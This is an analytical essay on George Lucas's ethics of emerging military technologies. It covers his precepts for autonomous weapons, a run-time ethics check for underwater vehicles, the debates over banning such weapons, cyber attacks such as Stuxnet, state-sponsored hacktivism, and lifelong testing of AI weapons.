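The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new version inadequate and said it did not radically change the old one. The 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the update should also cover the software that selects targets and directs weapons.

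The Pentagon, meanwhile, wants a new four-star command for unmanned forces to begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Unmanned weapons don't necessarily pick their own targets, but autonomy now seems less likely to stay in the narrow, scripted role Lucas expected than it did in 2012.

### The eleven precepts

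In *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies*, published in the *Utah Law Review* in 2013, Lucas complained that people used "ethics" to mean so many things that the word confused the debate. He preferred soft law, meaning agreed standards of good practice that are not legally binding. Gary Marchant, a law professor and fellow member of CETMONS, had proposed with several colleagues that people who develop and use new weapons should write down the limits they already observe. Lucas called such limits emergent norms and summarized them in eleven precepts of his own.

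The first four precepts cover when a military may use a new technology and when it should. A lawful mission stays lawful if reliable software replaces the pilot, unless the weapon itself is illegal or evil in itself (precept 1). Those who send soldiers on justified missions must reduce the soldiers' risk as much as possible (2), and they do not owe the enemy a fair fight (3). Forces must choose the available means that is likely to comply most closely with the law of armed conflict (4).

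Precept 3 is the most questionable of these. Lucas describes the adversary as engaged in "presumably illegal and morally unjustifiable activities" and gives the Taliban and drug cartels as examples. But almost every army believes that about its enemy. He is more convincing when he says that war is not a sport and that nobody has to give up a technical advantage to make it fair.

Precept 5, the Arkin test, allows a machine to work beside people or replace them if its makers can show that it complies with the law and the rules of engagement at least as reliably as people would in similar circumstances. If the machine is expected both to comply better than people and to reduce the risk to one's own side, using it becomes a moral duty. Lucas compares this to the Turing test, in which a machine counts as intelligent if nobody can tell its answers from a person's. Both tests measure only behaviour,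 so a machine can pass without understanding anything.

Precept 10 makes the test measurable by requiring testers to establish, before trials begin, how well people perform under the conditions in which the military expects to use the machine. The machine must match or beat that performance. This prevents a manufacturer from choosing an easy target after seeing the results. A pass in open water is also little evidence of how the machine would perform in a crowded harbour.

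Under Precept 6, no one may delegate a decision to attack solely to an unmanned system without human oversight, and the people involved remain accountable for the attack.

Precepts 7 to 9 deal with the makers. Engineers who follow the precepts in good faith and test rigorously have taken due care, and their work is legal and morally justifiable (7). If the machine malfunctions anyway, product liability law applies and victims receive compensation (8). If the makers skipped tests, falsified results or were culpably ignorant, they face prosecution for criminal negligence or even war crimes (9). Lucas would allow the death penalty where domestic law provides for it.

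Under precept 11, everyone who designs, buys or uses these systems must attend a seminar of at least eight hours and sign a copy of the precepts.

Much of this is hardly soft law. Lucas rejected a ban partly because many states would ignore it, but precept 9 relies on the International Criminal Court, which the United States has never joined. He also calls the list a consensus, but some of the people he was arguing with wanted to outlaw the weapons altogether, so it is better read as his proposal for what they might agree on.

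### Do precepts 5 and 6 fit together?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Navy tests a human crew and a machine on the same 1,000 simulated encounters with small boats. The crew mistakenly attacks a civilian boat 30 times and the machine 12 times. They are equally good at finding hostile boats. The crew's 30 errors are the benchmark for precept 5, so the machine passes. If it also keeps sailors out of danger, the Navy has a duty to use it. But precept 6 forbids the Navy to leave the attack to the machine alone.

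If an officer approves each attack and stops 5 of the 12 mistaken ones, 7 remain, and both precepts support keeping her. But if she can also order attacks that the machine has declined, and 10 of those are mistaken, the total rises to 17, compared with 12 for the machine alone. Precept 4 then favours removing her, because the machine complies more closely with the law without her, while precept 6 requires her to stay.

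The two precepts don't strictly contradict each other, since precept 5 sets the standard machines must meet and precept 6 limits how people may use them. But fewer errors cannot be the whole reason for precept 6, or it would no longer apply once machines made fewer errors on their own. The obvious alternative is that a person should be accountable for a killing whatever the error rate. Lucas credits the principle to the philosopher Peter Asaro, who wanted a ban, but he doesn't explain in the essay why it should still apply when a machine would do better alone.

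The numbering suggests that precept 6, on human oversight, may have been added late. Precept 8 refers to due care as precept 6, although it is now precept 7, and precept 7 requires designers to comply rigorously with precepts 1 to 5, leaving out precept 6. An earlier draft that went straight from the Arkin test to due care would explain both discrepancies.

Lucas also leaves "oversight" undefined. It could mean that an officer approves every shot, or that she watches and can call the machine back. It might even mean that she approved the mission before launch and then lost contact.

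### A yes-or-no check for underwater vehicles

Lucas helped to apply these ideas to real vehicles with three Monterey colleagues, Donald Brutzman, Duane Davis and Robert McGhee. The engineers had already published a version of the system without him, *An Implemented Universal Mission Controller with Run Time Ethics Checking* (2012). The joint paper, *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2013), describes software organized like the crew of a submarine. The lowest level steers, like the enlisted sailors; the middle level handles tasks such as navigation and search, like the watch officers; and the top level selects the next goal, like the captain.

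The top level knows only whether the last goal succeeded or failed. The paper's main example is a search mission:

| Goal | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search area A | Go to goal 2 | Go to goal 3 |
| 2. Take a sample in area A | Go to goal 3 | Return |
| 3. Search area B | Go to goal 4 | Go to goal 4 |
| 4. Meet another vehicle in area C | Return | Return |

The ethics check adds the question of whether the vehicle can carry out each goal ethically before it begins. The vehicle may have to confirm, for instance, that it is outside a hazardous area. The constraints also apply while the vehicle works, and a violation counts as failure. In one test, a person answered "no" for area A, so the program moved on to area B. After a second "no", it aborted the mission.

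Because such a mission has no loops and only a limited number of paths, people can test every path before launch. A mission specialist can then approve the orders and accept legal responsibility for errors in them. This is an advantage over software whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.

The paper's harder case is an enemy submarine that escapes into a protected marine preserve. The pursuing vehicle either ends the pursuit and returns to base or refers the decision to its commanders. In *Automated warfare*, Lucas uses a similar example from disputed Asian waters and points out that a human captain's standing orders would require the same thing.

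The check works only if each question has a definite yes-or-no answer. The vehicle can use a chart to determine where a preserve begins, but proportionality depends on comparing expected civilian harm with military gain, and the paper calls the concerns behind it "vaguely-defined and imprecisely quantifiable". The underwater setting avoids much of this difficulty because few civilians are there. In the printed ethics tests, a person typed the answers, so the tests covered the mission's logic and not whether a vehicle could recognise a civilian. The engineers continued the work without Lucas as a co-author, and the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* still presented it in 2017.

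### The dispute over a ban

Sharkey, Asaro and the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow led the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wanted international law to prohibit autonomous armed robots. Sharkey warned that ever more complex software would behave unpredictably, with disastrous results. Lucas replied that simple machines in scripted missions avoid the problem. In 2012 he also mocked the fear that a robot in Afghanistan would mistake a shepherd for an insurgent. But at Santa Clara a year later, he said robots were not technically capable of ground fighting in Afghanistan, so nobody would use them for it. By then he largely agreed with Sharkey about what the machines could do. The two men still disagreed about whether law or military good sense would keep the machines out of places they couldn't handle.

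Asaro's principle of nondelegation became precept 6, so he and Lucas disagreed mainly about how to enforce it. Asaro wanted a treaty, whereas Lucas trusted professional standards and existing law.

Sparrow was known for arguing that if a fully autonomous weapon kills civilians unlawfully, it seems unfair to blame a commander who didn't choose the target or a manufacturer who couldn't foresee the choice, and absurd to punish the machine. Lucas answered that a machine cannot commit a war crime, and that the law already covers people who design or use such machines recklessly. His answer works well for recklessness, but it is less satisfying when a carefully tested weapon kills a family and nobody was negligent. Under Precept 8 the survivors would get money, but nobody would be to blame. Lucas could fairly reply that ordinary weapons also cause blameless accidents, but in Sparrow's case the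 weapon selected the target, as it was built to do.

Human Rights Watch called for a ban in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. Lucas thought the report well intentioned but often poorly informed on technical matters. He said a ban would be unenforceable and might also hold back robots for disaster relief. The objection about disaster relief is weak, because a treaty can ban weapons without banning rescue robots. The objection about enforcement is stronger, though states have broken the ban on chemical weapons and few people think that ban is worthless.

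Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, proposed in January 2013 that lethal autonomous weapons should count as *mala in se*, evil in themselves, like rape and biological weapons. Lucas saw that this would defeat his first precept, which makes an exception for such means. He replied that the comparison was not obvious and that Wallach relied on the "largely discredited objection" that machines cannot be held accountable. But Lucas says in the same essay that machines cannot be held accountable. He presumably meant that this doesn't matter as long as people can be, which Sparrow denies.

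Much of the public anger about drones concerned the targeted killing of suspected terrorists, and Lucas tried to separate that policy from the technology. "It is the policy, not the platform, which needs examination," he said after the Santa Clara talk, adding that he suspected the United States had come to rely on the policy too much. The run-time paper partly agrees with the critics, acknowledging that drones make some missions feasible that nobody would otherwise attempt.

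By 2026 the dispute was about actual cases rather than forecasts. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow discusses a Russian drone that reportedly killed three Ukrainian civilians after homing in on propane tanks at a petrol station. He doubts that it was fully autonomous, because people had chosen the kind of target and the station. He also finds it hard to worry much about an anti-tank mine that can distinguish a tank from a tractor. Lucas could accept all of this, but Sparrow also describes an American anti-ship missile that picks out the most valuable ship in a group, which gives it more autonomy than the cruise missile Lucas had in mind in 2012. Sparrow still wants a ban, and expects militaries to hand over more and more targeting decisions to machines unless people join together to stop them.

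In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs), the political theorist Elke Schwarz criticizes the legal standard itself. She thinks that work on "responsible AI" has focused on meeting legal requirements and risks hollowing out ethics, since a lawful act may still be wrong. For her, responsibility is a relation between people, in which those who use force must treat everyone it affects as human. A machine could pass the Arkin test even if nobody had treated the people affected that way.

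The law also permits a great deal. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Pentagon policy that requires AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Lucas's precepts are stricter, because precept 6 requires human oversight even where a machine would obey the law without it.

Schwarz would rather ask whether what we are doing now will lead to a more violent future. Lucas had raised much the same worry in "Postmodern War", where he feared that new weapons would make force the easiest option. His precepts don't address it, because they begin with a mission that someone has already judged justified.

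## What did he write on cyber conflict and, later, on AI in weapons?

Lucas came to cyber conflict as a sceptic. Richard Clarke, a former White House security adviser, had warned of derailed trains, falling aircraft and clouds of chlorine gas. In a talk at Oxford in November 2011, Lucas (2011) said that such warnings were turning into hysteria and might misdirect money and power. But he thought Thomas Rid of King's College London went too far in denying that a cyber war had ever happened or ever would.

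He was more worried about who made the weapons. Most came from intelligence agencies, whose staff don't usually think in terms of the law of armed conflict. Some of the agencies' computer scientists had begun to ask whether they were being ordered to build weapons that deliberately targeted civilians, and philosophers had little to offer them. Lawyers had been debating cyber attacks for years, but Lucas counted Randall Dipert's December 2010 article as the first on cyber warfare by an ethicist. His Monterey colleagues Denning and Strawser likewise observed in *Moral Cyber Weapons* that most scholars had asked only whether cyber attacks were legal. Dipert thought the new weapons had made just war thinking inadequate, but Lucas thought the old principles would do if people applied them by analogy.

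### Four attacks and a set of conditions

In 2013, Lucas published his conditions for a justified cyber attack. The attacker needs a compelling reason, must have tried every reasonable alternative, and must expect further delay to make matters worse. The attack must aim only at military targets and do no more harm than is proportionate to the threat. The attacker must also make every effort to spare civilians and their property.

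He had already tried out most of these ideas on four cases at Oxford. In 2007 Estonia moved a war memorial from the centre of its capital to a military cemetery, and attackers, presumably Russian, overwhelmed the country's banks and communications with internet traffic. Jenkins (2017), in a review of *Ethics and Cyber Warfare*, says Estonia considered asking NATO for military help. Lucas thought the attack failed every test, because moving a statue is no cause for war, diplomacy had been working, and the attackers targeted civilians.

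He approved of two cyber attacks that accompanied conventional force. Israel disabled Syria's air defences in September 2007 before bombing a suspected nuclear site, and a cyber attack preceded Russia's invasion of Georgia in 2008. Lucas said that both hit only military targets and belonged to conflicts serious enough to justify force. His verdict on Georgia is hard to defend, because a cyber attack that prepares the way for an unjustified invasion is no better than the invasion, and by 2014 he was describing the targets there as government organisations as well as military sites.

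Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. The United States and Israel are usually suspected of making it, but neither has admitted it. It spread to many countries but did nothing unless it found Siemens software controlling an array of exactly 984 centrifuges, the machines Iran was using to enrich uranium. Its makers set it to delete itself in June 2012.

For Lucas, the compelling reason was Iran's nuclear programme, which he believed was illegal and aimed at building a weapon. But Iran didn't yet have a nuclear weapon, so Stuxnet was a preventive attack, and preventive war is normally illegal. Lucas relied on the political theorist Michael Walzer, who would let a state strike before an attack is imminent if the threat is real, other means have failed and waiting would increase the danger. Years of diplomacy and sanctions had not stopped Iran from enriching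 uranium, which helps to meet the last two conditions.

It is less clear whether the target was military. Iran said its programme was for civilian energy. If that was true, Stuxnet damaged civilian industry. This condition therefore depends on the same disputed intelligence as the compelling reason.

Stuxnet best meets the standards of proportionality and care for civilians. It killed nobody and did not harm the other computers it passed through. Lucas overstated this at Oxford when he said it "didn't break anything", since it was designed to wreck centrifuges. He later treated it as the exception among cyber attacks because it did physical damage.

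Ralph Langner, the German security expert whom Lucas credited with discovering the Stuxnet worm, called the attack reckless because hackers could now study the code and turn it against other countries' industry. Lucas replied that a weapon like Stuxnet takes hundreds of experts years to build, and that they also need the target's equipment to practise on, including centrifuges too large for a teenager's bedroom. This is a good answer to concerns about teenage hackers, but it doesn't address hostile governments, and it depends on how scarce the expertise was in 2011.

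It also leaves out retaliation. In August 2012 an attack erased data across the network of Aramco, the Saudi oil company, and American officials seemed quite certain that Iranian agents had done it in retaliation for the damage from Stuxnet and a related program called Flame. If Stuxnet's makers could have foreseen such a reprisal, they should have included its harm when judging whether their own attack was proportionate.

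### When a cyber weapon becomes a duty

In the 2013 essay, Lucas argued that a cyber attack can be obligatory as well as permissible. He derived this mainly from precept 4 of his list for robots, on choosing the means that best complies with the law. For example, the law might allow an air force to bomb a radar station staffed by twenty conscripts. If a program could blind the radar for the night without killing them, then by Lucas's argument the commander would have to use it.

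An example from his Oxford talk shows how commanders might resist. Before NATO bombed Libya in 2011, the United States considered a cyber attack on the country's air defences but decided against it. Lucas had heard two explanations. One was that there was no time to build the weapon, since each has to fit its particular target. The other was that the Americans had one ready but didn't want to reveal it for such a minor purpose, because a cyber weapon works only once. A lack of time is a good excuse, but saving the weapon for later is harder to justify on Lucas's principle, which is about choosing among the weapons available for the present mission, without regard to the next war.

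Lucas also worried that governments would use bloodless weapons as a first resort rather than a last one. Strictly, his argument doesn't encourage that, because the duty arises only when force is already justified. But the government that wants to attack usually decides whether force is justified, and it may decide more quickly when it expects little bloodshed.

### Can norms come from practice?

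In *Ethics and Cyber Warfare* (2017), Lucas asked where the rules for cyber conflict should come from. Legal scholars convened by NATO had tried to apply existing international law to it in the Tallinn Manual of 2013. Lucas admired their skill but thought the manual had failed. In *State-Sponsored Hacktivism and the Advent of "Soft War"* (2014), he pointed out that few countries outside NATO had accepted it, and that the United States, Russia and China seemed to agree on only one cyber issue, their opposition to further legislation.

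Lucas put his hope in emergent norms. He argued that most of the law on armed conflict codified what practitioners had already come to accept, and that people are more likely to keep rules they have made themselves. His best example is Cold War espionage. Rival spies came to share an understanding about how to treat captured agents, when to exchange prisoners and how to avoid accidental escalation. They kept to these limits, which no treaty or published code required, because doing so let both sides go on spying.

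Lucas argues that norms come from practitioners' reflection on the better and worse features of what they do, and on the purposes it serves. This answers the objection that what states commonly do need not be right. States often steal secrets from one another, for example, and nobody thinks that repetition makes theft honest. The attack on Estonia could therefore produce a norm against such attacks, even if states went on making them.

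This answers the simplest form of the objection, but anyone who reflects on better and worse practice needs a standard for telling them apart. Lucas took his from the just war tradition. He judged the four attacks by principles such as last resort and proportionality, and then presented much the same principles as norms emerging from the cases. That may be sound moral reasoning, but it doesn't show that the states involved had reached those principles themselves.

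Lucas wrote that the major powers were "stumbling, blindly and inadvertently, toward a consensus". Jenkins doubted that the consensus went very deep, because governments can all endorse proportionality and still disagree about which attacks are proportionate. One of Lucas's examples supports this doubt. He cited the exchanges between Iran, Israel and the United States as evidence of a shared interest in proportionate response and military necessity, but the attacks he attributed to Iran hit banks and an oil company, targets that his own conditions would forbid.

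The Cold War comparison has another limit. Spies had good reason to protect captured spies, since they might be captured themselves, but cyber officers have less reason to protect a foreign bank's customers, who have no part in the reflection that is supposed to produce the norms.

### Did he predict state-sponsored hacktivism?

Hacktivists break into, deface or shut down computer systems for political ends. Lucas used the term "state-sponsored hacktivism" for governments' use of the same methods against one another. In his profile of Lucas, Sandstrom says that *Ethics and Cyber Warfare* "first predicted" the rise of state-sponsored hacktivism.

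The dates don't support this. Lucas's 2014 article already described state-sponsored hacktivism as under way, with evidence going back to Georgia in 2008. For instance, a supposedly independent group attacked American banks in September 2012 in protest at a film about Muhammad, but Lucas noticed that it chose mainly banks that were complying with sanctions on Iran. Its announcement also came from the same Twitter account as messages about the Aramco attack a few weeks earlier, which a different group had claimed. Lucas inferred that the Iranian government was probably behind both attacks.

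Lucas credited colleagues, including Michael Gross of the University of Haifa, with the term "soft war" for conflict without conventional weapons. He traced the idea to two Chinese colonels who in 1999 proposed ways of resisting the United States, which was too strong to fight conventionally.

Lucas deserves credit for arguing that states would prefer a steady run of thefts and disruptions too small to start a war, when others were expecting a cyber Pearl Harbor. In *State Sponsored Hacktivism and the Rise of 'Soft' War*, an expanded version of the article, he added the attack on Sony Pictures over *The Interview*, a comedy that North Korea wanted to suppress. Russia's interference in the 2016 American election then made the subject famous. Potts (2017), in *The values and moral quandaries of cyber war*, praised the book's framework but thought Lucas had not fully dealt with state-sponsored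 hacktivism, the topic for which Sandstrom singles out the book.

Lucas hoped that soft war would replace some of the killing in ordinary war with damage that is easier to repair, but whether it does depends on the target. He included medical care among the services that soft-war attacks can disrupt, and patients may die if a hospital loses its records.

### Secrecy and consent after Snowden

On 5 June 2013 Lucas published an article arguing that people's security might require some loss of privacy online. The *Guardian* ran the first of Edward Snowden's disclosures the same day. Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, had leaked documents showing that the agency was collecting communications data on a huge scale. Lucas later called his article "star-crossed and ill-timed", since officials had already settled the question in secret.

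He returned to it in January 2014 in Lucas (2014), *NSA Management Directive #424*, arguing that whatever one thinks of Snowden's conduct, Snowden was right about publicity and informed consent. On this view, a policy that affects the whole public is justified only if the public would agree to it when fully informed. Lucas saw that this raises a problem for spying and undercover police work, which can't succeed if the government announces every detail. In a note he asked whether existing law is enough to show the public's consent, or whether the government must also declare how it interprets the law when the resulting policy is bound to be controversial.

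Lucas did not defend leaking in general, and argued elsewhere that whistle-blowers must show they do less harm than they expose and must submit their judgment to the public. He thought many failed the second test and were prone to self-righteousness. But in Snowden's case the public could hardly have judged the surveillance programme without the leak.

By the time of the book, Lucas was defending the programme itself, with restrictions. According to Jenkins, he criticised the NSA only for its secrecy, dismissed the case for anonymity online and relied on "rigorous adversarial review" to prevent abuse. Jenkins was unconvinced, noting that the court which reviews American surveillance requests had rejected fewer than one in a thousand. Lucas also acknowledged that the public lacked evidence on whether the programmes worked, so by his own principle of informed consent, the public was in no position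 to agree to them.

### From professional codes to the causes of war

*Ethics and Cyber Warfare* ended with a call for a professional code for cyber warriors. In *Law, Ethics and Emerging Military Technologies*, published in 2022, Lucas (2023) extended the idea to engineers, soldiers and health workers. These professions already oblige their members to avoid recklessness and criminal negligence, and he asked how they could strengthen such voluntary limits, since law tends to lag behind invention. Professional codes work best where a profession can expel people who break them. A medical board can stop a doctor from practising, but no comparable body licenses most of the programmers who write software for weapons. Checketts (2024) reviewed the book briefly in *Theology and Science*.

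In *From Future War to Future Peace*, his essay on the retired US Air Force general Robert Latiff, Lucas (2024) disputes Latiff's argument that new military technologies make wars easier to fight and therefore more likely. Lucas once shared this fear but now calls it a widespread fallacy. He argues that wars have political and economic causes, while technology affects how destructive they are and who wins. He says no war has happened because somebody had built drones or precision-guided bombs, and he challenges his opponents to name one. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the Hamas attack of October 2023 had other causes.

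Lucas is right that Latiff's inference is hard to prove. But he had the same worry in 2010 and again at Oxford, and he doesn't explain in the essay why he changed his mind. He also concedes that precise weapons and an all-volunteer army have insulated the American public from the consequences of its leaders' policies, so people let those leaders use force too readily. If that is true, technology does make some wars easier to start, though it is only one cause among several.

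Near the end he warns that AI and cyber technology pose "a clear and present danger". He says growing reliance on automation risks accidents and political misperceptions, and he compares this to the nuclear standoff, when the world's survival sometimes depended on one person's common sense. He mentions Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. An accident like this could start a war that no government wanted, so this view contradicts Lucas's claim that wars are "not at all" due to new inventions.

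His remedy was to test AI weapons throughout their working lives. Engineers would verify that a system meets its specification and validate that it does what its users need, and somebody would be accountable for any faults they found. A single test before delivery isn't enough, because an update or an unfamiliar battlefield can change how the software behaves. Lucas wanted such a regime established "for the first time", though the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons had already required rigorous testing, with further tests after changes to a system. He hoped that the IEEE, an engineers' professional body, and the states that belong to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons would establish the regime, and said both were already working on one.

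Agreement on common standards still seemed some way off in April 2026, when Giordano and Annett called for shared norms on military AI in *Controlling Command* (2026). They would authorise systems for combat if they can explain their actions clearly. A weapon with an excellent record that could not give intelligible reasons for its actions would pass Lucas's Arkin test but fail theirs.
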